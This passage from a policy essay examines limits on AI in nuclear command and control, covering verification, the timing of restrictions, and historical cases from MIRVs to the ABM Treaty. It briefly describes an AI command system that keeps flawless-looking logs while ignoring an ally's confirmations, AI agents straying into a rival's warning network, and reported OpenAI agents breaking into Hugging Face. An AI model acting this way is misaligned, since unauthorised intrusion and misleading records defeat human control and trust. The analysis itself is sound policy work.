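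This reasoning doesn't extend to every limit. A country that gave up AI for tracking mobile launchers, or for early warning, would lose a valuable military capability while a cheating rival kept it. Such limits resemble cuts in missiles, and the case for waiting until states can verify compliance is much stronger.

Even good verification helps only if someone acts on the findings. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives this argument some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile but did not leave the treaty until 2019, and waiting for better detection would not have shortened that delay.

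### What inspectors could check

Much recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the chips used to train and run large models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the researcher Baker's view that verification may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on this hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes gathering nearly all AI chips in monitored sites, and notes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Monitoring chips would be of little use for NC3, because a model that classifies radar tracks may be small enough to run on an ordinary computer inside a bunker.

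A government could use cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular output while keeping the model secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which such a proof took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) for one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for use during an attack but fast enough for an audit afterwards. However, proof that an approved model ran would not rule out a forbidden model running on another machine.

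*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. AI inspectors might therefore do better to check the people and equipment around the software. The table applies this idea to nuclear command.

| What to check | A possible method | What a rival would learn | How a state could cheat |
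|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Officers demonstrate the launch steps on a training console | How long a launch takes and who has to approve it | Use other procedures in wartime |
| Exercises | Observers watch a launch crew carry out a drill | Reaction times and how orders travel | Leave an automatic mode switched off |
| Physical separation | Inspectors confirm that a launch needs a person's physical action | Which part to disable, or where weapons are | Rebuild the connection after the visit |
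| Records of authorisation | The state seals its logs and opens a sample later | Staffing and the pace of drills | Enter false records |

Demonstrations of procedures would be the easiest to arrange, but they would be weak evidence, since a government can demonstrate one set of rules and follow another. Even a demonstration on a training console could reveal that a launch needs two officers and four minutes, and an attacker would then know how long it had to kill them.

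Exercises are harder to fake because crews have to perform under pressure. As a modest start, the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that states notify each other of exercises involving autonomous systems. Observers could come later, as they did for troop exercises in Europe. They would see that people can launch the weapons, but this would not rule out that a machine could launch them too.

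Random site inspections would help against only some kinds of cheating. Suppose a state has 100 launch sites and has secretly automated ten of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have about a 67 per cent chance of reaching at least one automated site. But if the state has instead automated the central command post that sends the orders, every launch site will look normal.

Physical separation would give stronger evidence. A state could build its launch circuit with a gap that only a person turning a key can close, and no other electrical path to the missile. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes limited-scope software inspections to establish whether any AI in a system could control a regulated function. Inspectors using that approach here would examine only the equipment on either side of the gap. They would not need to see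 the warning software, because it could not complete the circuit whatever it recommended.

A physical gap would also slow cheating. A state can install forbidden software an hour after the inspectors leave, but rewiring hundreds of launchers takes longer and involves more people who might reveal it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gap lowers λ and raises τ. But the wiring of a launch console is itself a valuable secret. Inspectors would need a device, similar to the 1987 scanner, to report whether a bypass existed without displaying the circuit, and both governments would have to trust it.

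Storing warheads away from their missiles is a simpler kind of separation, since no computer can launch a warhead that people haven't mounted. Outside analysts believe that India and Pakistan store many of their warheads this way in peacetime. Inspectors could confirm the separation with neutron detectors, which New START inspectors used to check objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024) lists similar physical checks for warheads, including monitoring of containers, visits to declared sites and open displays. But an inspector who confirms that a missile is unarmed also learns where it is and that it cannot be launched soon. The United States and Russia, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, would first have to change their whole posture.

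Sharing records could expose fewer secrets if states sealed them in advance. Each day a government would run its log of drills and authorisations through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and give the code to its rival. The code reveals nothing about the log, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. After a year, the rival could ask to see a few days' entries and check them against the codes. This would prevent a government from rewriting its records after an incident, but not from writing false ones initially. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical command system that displays perfect logs of confirmations exchanged with an ally's command system but discounts those confirmations in its own reasoning. The log would also contain no entry for an automatic launch mode that nobody had ever used.

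None of these checks would reveal how a model filters what a president sees. To find that out, inspectors would need the model, its training data or a long series of its inputs and outputs, and an attacker could use any of these to learn how to deceive it. A limit on AI in warning and decision support therefore faces both obstacles, since states would be strongly tempted to cheat and the monitoring needed to deter them would be unsafe. The pessimism of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is probably justified for such limits. It is less convincing for a ban on letting machines start a launch, because few states would gain by breaking that ban in secret. States can agree to the ban before they can verify it, and they could add a physical check later.

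Waiting also has drawbacks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Other differences remained, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August did not ban underground tests. The two countries carried out more than a thousand of these before states signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

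## Strategic stability and the timing of limits

People who want early limits on AI in nuclear forces fear that governments will come to rely on the software, as the American weapons laboratories came to rely on underground nuclear tests over decades. In 1978 the heads of the two main laboratories lobbied President Jimmy Carter against a complete test ban, arguing that they needed tests to keep the arsenal reliable.

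### Limits before deployment

The argument for early limits has two premises. The first is that governments find it harder to give up a system already in service than never to acquire it, because armed forces come to depend on the systems they deploy and the people who build and run those systems argue for keeping them. The second is that governments deploy systems faster than they negotiate limits on them. If both are true, a limit that governments could easily accept today may no longer be achievable by the time diplomats have drafted it.

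Suppose officers in a warning centre compare satellite and radar readings themselves until a model takes over the task. Five years later, most of the officers who knew the old procedure have retired, and planners have written launch procedures based on the model's speed. A ban at that point would require retraining staff and rewriting the launch procedures, which a ban before the model was introduced would have avoided.

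These premises concern how much a government would give up by accepting a limit, so they don't establish that any government wants one. They also don't establish when that sacrifice would start to grow.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, neither side has enough warheads to disarm the other. With four per missile, an attacker could target every silo with 500 missiles and keep 500 in reserve, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

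President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Four days later, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks that Johnson had planned for that autumn did not begin until November 1969, under President Richard Nixon.

The delay mattered because a MIRV ban that relied on satellites and radar had to come before flight tests were complete, as Kieninger (2016) explains from American archives in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. American experts believed they could detect the tests from a distance, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests with its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the following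 year.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment but not production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. The American offer would have kept the Soviet Union from testing a weapon that the United States had already tested. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a test ban anyway. He also said that Washington had refused to let the delegation add a production ban to its offer.

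The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in June 1970, 22 months after the first test and nearly two years before it signed SALT. The Soviet Union followed in 1974. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the decade after SALT. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

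So deployment did move faster than diplomacy. Restraint had also become harder, but well before any missile entered service. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union built hundreds, and American leaders were counting on extra warheads to make up the difference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for faster development in January 1967, before there was anything to test. If AI follows the same pattern, even a limit proposed before deployment may come too late to be easy, because a military starts to depend on a system when it cancels the alternatives.

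The evidence that constituencies blocked the ban is more mixed. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control scholar Michael Krepon accepts that Nixon could not easily oppose the Pentagon, but notes that he defied hawks over relations with China. Krepon gives more weight to the Soviet build-up and the American wish to be able to destroy Soviet weapons. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts that this was candid, because everyone involved had known what would follow. On Krepon's account, the United States left MIRVs unrestricted because its leaders wanted them, and an earlier start to the talks might not have changed that.

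Late limits were still possible. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from all land-based missiles, but the treaty never entered into force.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. States adopted one on 13 October 1995, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By then the weapons were close to full-scale production, as Human Rights Watch notes, and both China and the United States had developed lasers that could blind soldiers. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes the protocol as the first ban in more than a century on using a specific weapon before it was widely deployed. Armies have not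 fielded such lasers on a large scale since.

The conference's other main task was to strengthen the rules on landmines, which armies already used all over the world. SIPRI records that the delegates completed only the laser protocol. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments negotiated on both weapons in the same weeks and under the same rules. They could agree to restrict laser weapons, which few of them had deployed, but not to tighten the rules on landmines, on which many relied.

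The two weapons differed in other ways, though. Blinding lasers offered little military advantage over rifles, and the idea of deliberately blinding people horrified the public. These facts help explain why armies had not deployed the lasers and why governments agreed to ban them. The protocol also let armies keep most of the laser uses they wanted. It bans the use and transfer of weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not their production, and it allows blinding as a side effect of other military uses of lasers, such as range-finding.

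A ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons resembles the laser protocol, since few governments seem to want such a machine. AI for early warning, or for tracking an enemy's missiles, is more like MIRVs. Acting early helped with the laser protocol in 1995, but a limit on MIRVs at any date before June 1970 would still have come too late for a government that had already decided it needed them.

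### Reasons to wait

Opponents of early limits argue that rules written now may lock in the wrong categories. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how this can happen. Its drafters defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop space-based lasers to shoot down missiles, claimed that the treaty's limits on development and testing did not cover defences based on new physical principles. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and the dispute lasted until the Clinton administration dropped the claim in 1993.

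AI is harder to define than missile defence. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how people call something AI until it works and ordinary computing afterwards. A ban on "AI in early warning" could therefore cover less over time without anyone amending it. The risks may also change. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, expects engineers to solve some of today's problems while new, unpredictable ones appear. A rule against opaque models might therefore one day exclude the most reliable software.

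This is a good reason to write rules about functions, such as who may raise an alarm, instead of techniques, and to revise the rules regularly. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years and set up a commission to discuss ambiguous cases. Even so, its 1972 definition worked for thirteen years before the serious dispute began.

Another reason to wait is that AI might make nuclear war less likely, by giving leaders more time or reducing false alarms. Shanahan notes that many experts who warn about AI in nuclear command also see such benefits. How much the extra time would help depends on the attack. Suppose officers need ten minutes to confirm an attack and brief the president, and the forces need eight minutes to launch after an order. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 12 minutes to decide. Software that saved five minutes would raise this to 17 and relieve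 some of the pressure. But if a nearby submarine fires missiles that take 15 minutes, the president could launch before they land only with the software, and would have just two minutes to decide. The software would then create a temptation to launch in haste that did not exist before.

Nobody has good evidence on whether AI's benefits or dangers for strategic stability will be greater. Horowitz doubts that anyone can yet make even a weak empirical claim about its effect. The nearest evidence comes from people working with other machines. In an experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

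Horowitz expects trust in a military technology to pass through three periods. At first, people trust it more than it deserves. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, as when Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles after better ones were available. With experience, trust comes to match performance. He acknowledges that some technologies skip the first period.

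If he is right, permanent rules written during the period of excessive trust could keep out software that later proves safer than the officers it assists. But he also considers that period the most dangerous for stability. Anyone who opposes rules now because AI is immature has to explain why armed forces should be using it already. A limit that expired unless the parties renewed it would address both concerns better than waiting to set rules, provided armed forces could learn about the software in exercises while the limit was in force.

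### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A different objection is that limits on AI in NC3 would miss the reason why states might automate their nuclear forces in the first place. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A state puts some of its missiles on submarines or on road vehicles because a rival cannot destroy what it cannot find.
2. The rival uses AI to combine data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors, and begins to find them. None of this equipment belongs to anyone's NC3.
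3. The state's leaders doubt that enough of their missiles would survive a first strike.
4. They can build more missiles, hide them better, or plan to launch before the attack lands.
5. Launching in time requires fast warning and fast decisions, so they may give local commanders advance permission to fire, or hand more of the work to machines.
6. An agreement confined to NC3 forbids some of these responses but leaves the rival free to keep searching.

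A 1970 exchange between Soviet and American negotiators illustrates how a threat to missiles can lead to talk of launching them early. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1973) records that on 27 April the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, argued for a ban on producing MIRVs and denied that they would make deterrence more effective. He said that people who thought they would were reasoning as if missiles in fixed silos were a country's only weapons. He mentioned submarines, and added that, thanks to early-warning systems, the silos "may be empty" when the attack arrived because the missiles would already be in flight. The American delegate, Gerard Smith, asked whether a government should really launch on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". He said the United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack so that it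 would not have to launch on warning.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He suggests that this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why Russia, with weaker conventional forces, is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be even more tempted. The pattern is plausible, but nobody can test it with only nine nuclear-armed states and almost no confirmed deployments. States may also have other motives. Horowitz points out that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may want machines that need fewer of them.

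The weakest step is using AI to find the missiles. An attacker has to locate a mobile launcher, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. To disarm a rival, the attacker must do this for every launcher at nearly the same time. Undersea drones have little power and communicate poorly through water, and Horowitz thinks watching even the narrow passages used by British and Chinese submarines would take a very large number of sensors. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two researchers, adds that the defender can use decoys, tunnels and camouflage, move at night, and attack satellites.

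The size of an arsenal strongly affects whether any of it would survive an attack. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying an entire force of ten. Against a force of 100, that chance would fall to 0.6 per cent, and five launchers would survive on average. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A large force would be much less safe if one advance in software revealed every launcher at once. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a SIPRI paper of June 2025, likewise expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable.

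Submarines stay in service for decades, so the analysis may need to look beyond the near term. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of military science into each decade, making a new class of American submarines out of date before the last of them goes on patrol. The scenario is not a forecast, but a government ordering submarines now has to allow for it, and may respond to the fear of detection long before anyone builds sensors that can find them.

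### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 ABM Treaty directly limited missile defences, which can threaten a country's ability to retaliate. A defence can weaken a second strike because it has to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike, which may be few. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara made this kind of argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. By December 1970 the Soviet government had changed its mind and proposed an agreement on defences first, with offensive weapons to follow. Some American officials agreed with that order. They reasoned, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, that neither side would need more missiles to overcome defences that did not exist. Nixon insisted on dealing with defences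 and offensive weapons together.

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972) prohibited each side from defending its whole country against ballistic missiles. Each could have up to 100 interceptors around its capital and 100 around one field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The parties also promised not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They restricted several kinds of defence before deploying them, in line with the argument for early limits.

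The negotiators also had to deal with large radars, which can help stability by warning of an attack but can undermine it by guiding interceptors. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. The Soviet Union built one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites photographed it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

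A similar rule for AI would have to separate warning from tracking. That is harder, because a model that recognises missile launchers in satellite images looks the same whichever purpose it serves. States could more easily limit the equipment used with it. For example, they might agree not to lay seabed sensors in certain waters or not to follow each other's missile submarines with drones. They could only partly verify such promises, and a country proposing waters to protect would have to avoid revealing where its submarines patrol.

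The treaty's record supports this approach only in part. In its preamble, the two governments described limits on defences as a substantial factor in curbing the race in offensive weapons. But the race continued. Soviet defences had been one of the main reasons the United States built MIRVs, and it kept them after that reason disappeared. This is better evidence for the early-limits argument than anything in the talks of 1970.

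The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, including Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Russia may have wanted these weapons anyway, and Soviet designers had worked on some of the ideas much earlier. But by its own account, Russia responded to a threat to its ability to retaliate with a more autonomous weapon, and a limit on AI in NC3 alone would not have addressed that grievance.

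### What the three governments want to limit

American governments have preferred limits on nuclear decision-making to limits on missile defence. They promise human control over nuclear use but have accepted no new treaty limits on missile defence comparable to those in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield called Golden Dome. American governments justify missile defence partly by pointing to North Korea, whose small arsenal a modest defence might stop.

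Russia and China are more concerned with the threat to their forces. In a joint statement of May 2025, Putin and Xi criticised Golden Dome and said that offensive and defensive weapons cannot be considered separately. They also objected to American means of disabling missiles before launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's build-up probably stems partly from worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous.

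According to the same SIPRI paper, Ukraine has already carried out attacks of this sort, using AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. No rule about AI in Russian or American NC3 would have covered those drones, which belonged to a country without nuclear weapons.

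These preferences are partly self-serving. The United States would give up the most under limits on missile defence and tracking, because it leads in both. It would lose little from a limit confined to NC3, because its submarines are hard to find. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that an attacker with a working missile defence may not need to destroy every launcher. A defence that could not stop 100 missiles might well stop five, so the two American advantages would reinforce each other.

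### Which measures should start first

The arguments recommend different starting points.

| Main concern | Start with | Leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis stability | Incident channels, launch notices and clear statements of policy | Limits on forces |
| Arms race stability | Restraint on tracking retaliatory forces and on missile defence | Detailed rules for software in NC3 |
| Immature technology | Exercises, testing and temporary rules | Permanent definitions |

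Communication comes first for crisis stability because a false alarm could occur tomorrow, and rivals can exchange messages even during an arms race. The 1970 exchange on launch-on-warning took 22 days, from Semenov's remark to Smith's assurance that the United States had no such policy. The delegations cleared up a dangerous misunderstanding in that time but never agreed on MIRVs, the weapons that had prompted it.

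Restraint comes first for arms race stability because a state that fears for its retaliatory forces starts building up its arsenal years before a crisis, and a hotline does not reassure it that its submarines will survive.

The two aims can conflict. A satellite system that detects mobile launchers leaving their garages gives early warning of an attack, but it also shows an attacker where the launchers are. Limiting it would protect retaliatory forces but weaken warning. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It could keep a drone collision from turning into a battle, but it would also make it safer to follow Chinese submarines with drones. Beijing already suspects that safety arrangements mainly help American forces operate near its coast.

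An early ban on automated launch raises a similar problem. It would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would require the most vulnerable states to give up a possible safeguard while their rivals kept improving their sensors. Those states could still build more missiles, which would be safer in a crisis than automating launch but would feed an arms race. They might reasonably want some limits on tracking in return for accepting the ban.

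Distinguishing between starting a measure and finishing it resolves much of the disagreement about order. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis, but took almost five years to get from McNamara's argument at Glassboro to the ABM Treaty. If governments began work on both kinds of measure on the same day, they would probably finish the communication measures first, as crisis stability requires. If they waited for the communication measures to succeed before discussing missile defence or tracking, they could miss the period when restraint was easiest.

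## Proposals that combine the measures

Five published designs for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear command combine several measures, and none follows a strict order from awareness to limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists confidence-building measures drawn up after a tabletop exercise. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) sets out the European Leadership Network's proposal for a moratorium on risky models. Su and colleagues described SIPRI's pathways in October 2025. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University put forward an American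 and a Chinese set of proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

| Design | First | At the same time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues | Whatever takes least effort and collaboration | Renunciations, standards, training, crisis links | Full arms control, if states ever want it |
| Saltini | A pause on high-risk models in NC3 | Official talks on human control, unofficial technical talks | Norms based on an agreed way to assess risk |
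| Su and colleagues | Existing forums and easy goals | National standards, hotlines, rules of conduct | Common standards, a UN body |
| Sisson and Jiang | No single first step | Red lines, a definition of human control, a hotline | Not specified |
| Rome Declaration | No single first step | A treaty on AI in NC3, fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels | The elimination of nuclear weapons |

### A pause until governments agree on the risks

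Saltini starts with a limit because she fears a race in which governments install models they know are unreliable if they think a rival is about to gain an advantage. She wants the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to agree quickly not to put high-risk models into NC3. She considers large language models exceptionally dangerous there because they are opaque and unreliable. According to her summary, the halt would last until states had developed and agreed on a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. For less risky models, officials would hold bilateral talks on human control (track 1), while outside experts worked unofficially on practical ways to assure it (track 2).

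Russia's argument that rules are premature without common understanding would let a government delay restrictions by refusing to agree about the risks. Under Saltini's moratorium, the same refusal would keep the restriction in force, so a government that wanted the models would have a reason to finish the study. A government that was behind in AI might prolong the study to keep the restriction in place.

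The moratorium also needs a threshold for "high-risk", which the framework is partly meant to set. Saltini offers a scoring system as a starting point. If the five governments argued about scores before stopping anything, the pause would begin only after much of the study it was meant to allow time for. They could instead agree on a cruder rule without any scores, such as a two-year ban on large language models in NC3. That would prohibit harmless uses, such as summarising maintenance records, and still allow an opaque model that classifies radar tracks.

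Her own findings suggest that even a crude pause would meet resistance. Her project commissioned studies of the debates in four of the five countries and brought together experts from all five. It found that all five states saw value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. A pause would require them to give up something useful, at least for a while, whereas a ban on automated launch would require much less. During a pause, none of them could check that the others had complied.

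### Ranking measures by difficulty

Wehsener and colleagues thought full arms control for AI and nuclear weapons faced considerable obstacles. Major powers were reluctant to constrain a technology whose benefits and risks they did not yet understand, and it was unclear whether rules should cover the technology itself or particular uses of it. They looked for smaller steps instead and sorted them into four kinds:

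- agreeing, or signalling an intention, to renounce or limit AI in certain weapons and military systems
- agreeing on standards and norms for safe and responsible AI
- educating policymakers, decision-makers and diplomats
- adding crisis links or making existing ones more reliable and secure

They then placed their suggestions on scales according to the effort and collaboration each would take. This gives governments a practical order, showing an official with little time and no willing partner where to begin. But ease is a poor guide to value. If a training course takes a tenth of the effort of a joint renunciation and removes a hundredth as much risk, the renunciation reduces risk ten times as much per unit of effort, even though it ranks last for ease.

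In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes an earlier paper in which Sisson observed that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of any type of military crisis caused by AI. Governments that cannot rank dangers by probability may rank measures by difficulty instead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* similarly recommends that the official US–China dialogue take the most tractable subjects first, as the two governments did with nuclear command in 2024.

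The four kinds also do not fit the usual division between confidence-building and limits. A government can announce unilaterally that it will not let AI launch its missiles. The announcement is a form of transparency, and it becomes an agreed limit if a rival makes the same promise in return. Neither government therefore has to finish one kind of measure before starting the other.

In the tabletop exercise, players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines, and they discounted what the AI tools presented. The policymakers among them did not know enough about AI to evaluate the systems. Wehsener and colleagues thought that familiarity might lead officials towards informed use. That would be better than ignorance, but it could also mean that training programmes lead to more AI in nuclear command, rather than to the caution that some people expect from greater awareness.

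Su and colleagues also prefer easy goals, but they add work for governments to do at home. For example, regulators could set stricter requirements for software that might enter nuclear systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for risky civilian uses. Countries that already cooperate strategically could also build a common method for assessing AI risks across their nuclear forces. Governments could take both steps without waiting for a rival to act.

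### Red lines and a hotline

Sisson and Jiang worry about an AI system that interferes with a government's nuclear command network and leaves that government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports their proposals. Sisson would let only humans decide to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would draw explicit red lines against AI deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

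These parts work better together than separately. Suppose an American software agent enters a Chinese warning network by accident. If the two countries have only a hotline, Washington can call to explain, but it has never promised to keep its agents out. If they have only a red line, Beijing sees a broken promise and has no quick way to learn that nobody ordered the intrusion. With both, Washington can call to admit the breach, say it is shutting the agent down, and refer to a rule both governments have accepted.

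The definition matters because two governments could apply the same red line in very different ways. For example, an officer might authorise a defensive program in January to strike back at any intruder, and in June the program might disable part of a rival's command network. One government might say that a human had authorised the attack, while the other might say that no human had chosen the target. Jiang wants to settle such cases beforehand, so that governments that agree to the same words also agree to the same degree of autonomy.

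Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hotlines work well with China. She argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which could take days. If she is right, the hotline is the weakest part of the package for fast-moving incidents, and the red line would matter more because it could prevent some incidents. Leaders could also authorise duty officers in advance to send a short factual notice, as they already do for missile launches.

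The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which Su and colleagues suggest as a model, similarly combined a limit with communication. Each side promised, among other things, to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. An annex set out how commanders should contact each other when something went wrong. The agreement applied in peacetime. It covered the conduct of forces, so neither side had to disclose how its networks worked.

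Neither government has endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals. When Trump and Xi met later that month, they set up an incident channel but announced no red lines. Their officials had been discussing incident notification anyway, so this does not prove that the governments considered the whole package and rejected part of it. The outcome does fit the view in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which objects to approaching the official talks like an arms control negotiation aimed at mutual limits. Chris McGuire, a former official, would approach them that way. He wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest constraints on American capabilities.

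A ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command would constrain very little AI development, so people on both sides of that disagreement could accept it. The unofficial dialogue behind the proposals has lasted since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest, "not mutual trust".

### India and Pakistan's lists

India and Pakistan have an agreement that combines a limit with disclosure. Pakistan feared an attack on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, especially after Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A very large Indian military exercise near the border then brought the two countries close to war in the winter of 1986–87. On 31 December 1988, they promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations, which include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants,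 and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

The agreement took effect in January 1991, and the governments exchanged their first lists a year later. Each list reportedly left out an enrichment plant. The governments have exchanged lists every year since, including during the 2001–02 crisis and in January 2026, less than eight months after they fired missiles at each other.

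The limit depends on the list because a military planner cannot avoid a plant he does not know about. The list also reveals little that a rival could not find out, because reactors are large and do not move. A government can keep a plant secret by leaving it off the list, but an attacker could then claim not to have known what it was hitting. Each side can therefore choose between secrecy and protection for each site. The agreement has no inspectors and hardly needs them, since a country would know if one of its reactors had been bombed.

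In 1988, neither country had openly declared that it had nuclear weapons, and relations were poor. The agreement is a clear case of a limit adopted without prior openness or trust, and the openness it required came three years after it was signed. But the limit was easy to accept, because bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the attacker's own territory. It also did not lead to limits on the weapons themselves. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have been adding to their arsenals.

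American and Chinese negotiators could copy the structure in a ban on autonomous attacks against NC3. Each side might list its large warning radars, which anyone can photograph, and its warning satellites, whose orbits outsiders track. Neither would disclose the network addresses of its command posts or the routes of buried cables, because these would help an attacker much more than a reactor's coordinates do. The ban would also need different wording, because a promise modelled on the 1988 text would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which nobody "aimed". Governments would have to promise not to send their agents into the listed systems and also to keep them out.

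The 1988 agreement also shows what a narrow bundle leaves out. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The agreement does not count a command headquarters as a nuclear installation, so India did not violate it by striking near a site whose loss might have alarmed Pakistan more than the loss of a reactor.

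Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI-related operations could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. The two countries have had a military hotline for decades, but it did not help much on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later. A 2005 agreement required both governments to give notice of ballistic missile tests but did not cover cruise missiles. A new hotline for AI incidents would need to come with an explicit duty to use it.

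### Step by step, or prohibition first

The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part in the Rome assembly, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had asked states for more dialogue on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI. The Rome participants did not define "reckless", and every government would describe its own use of AI as careful.

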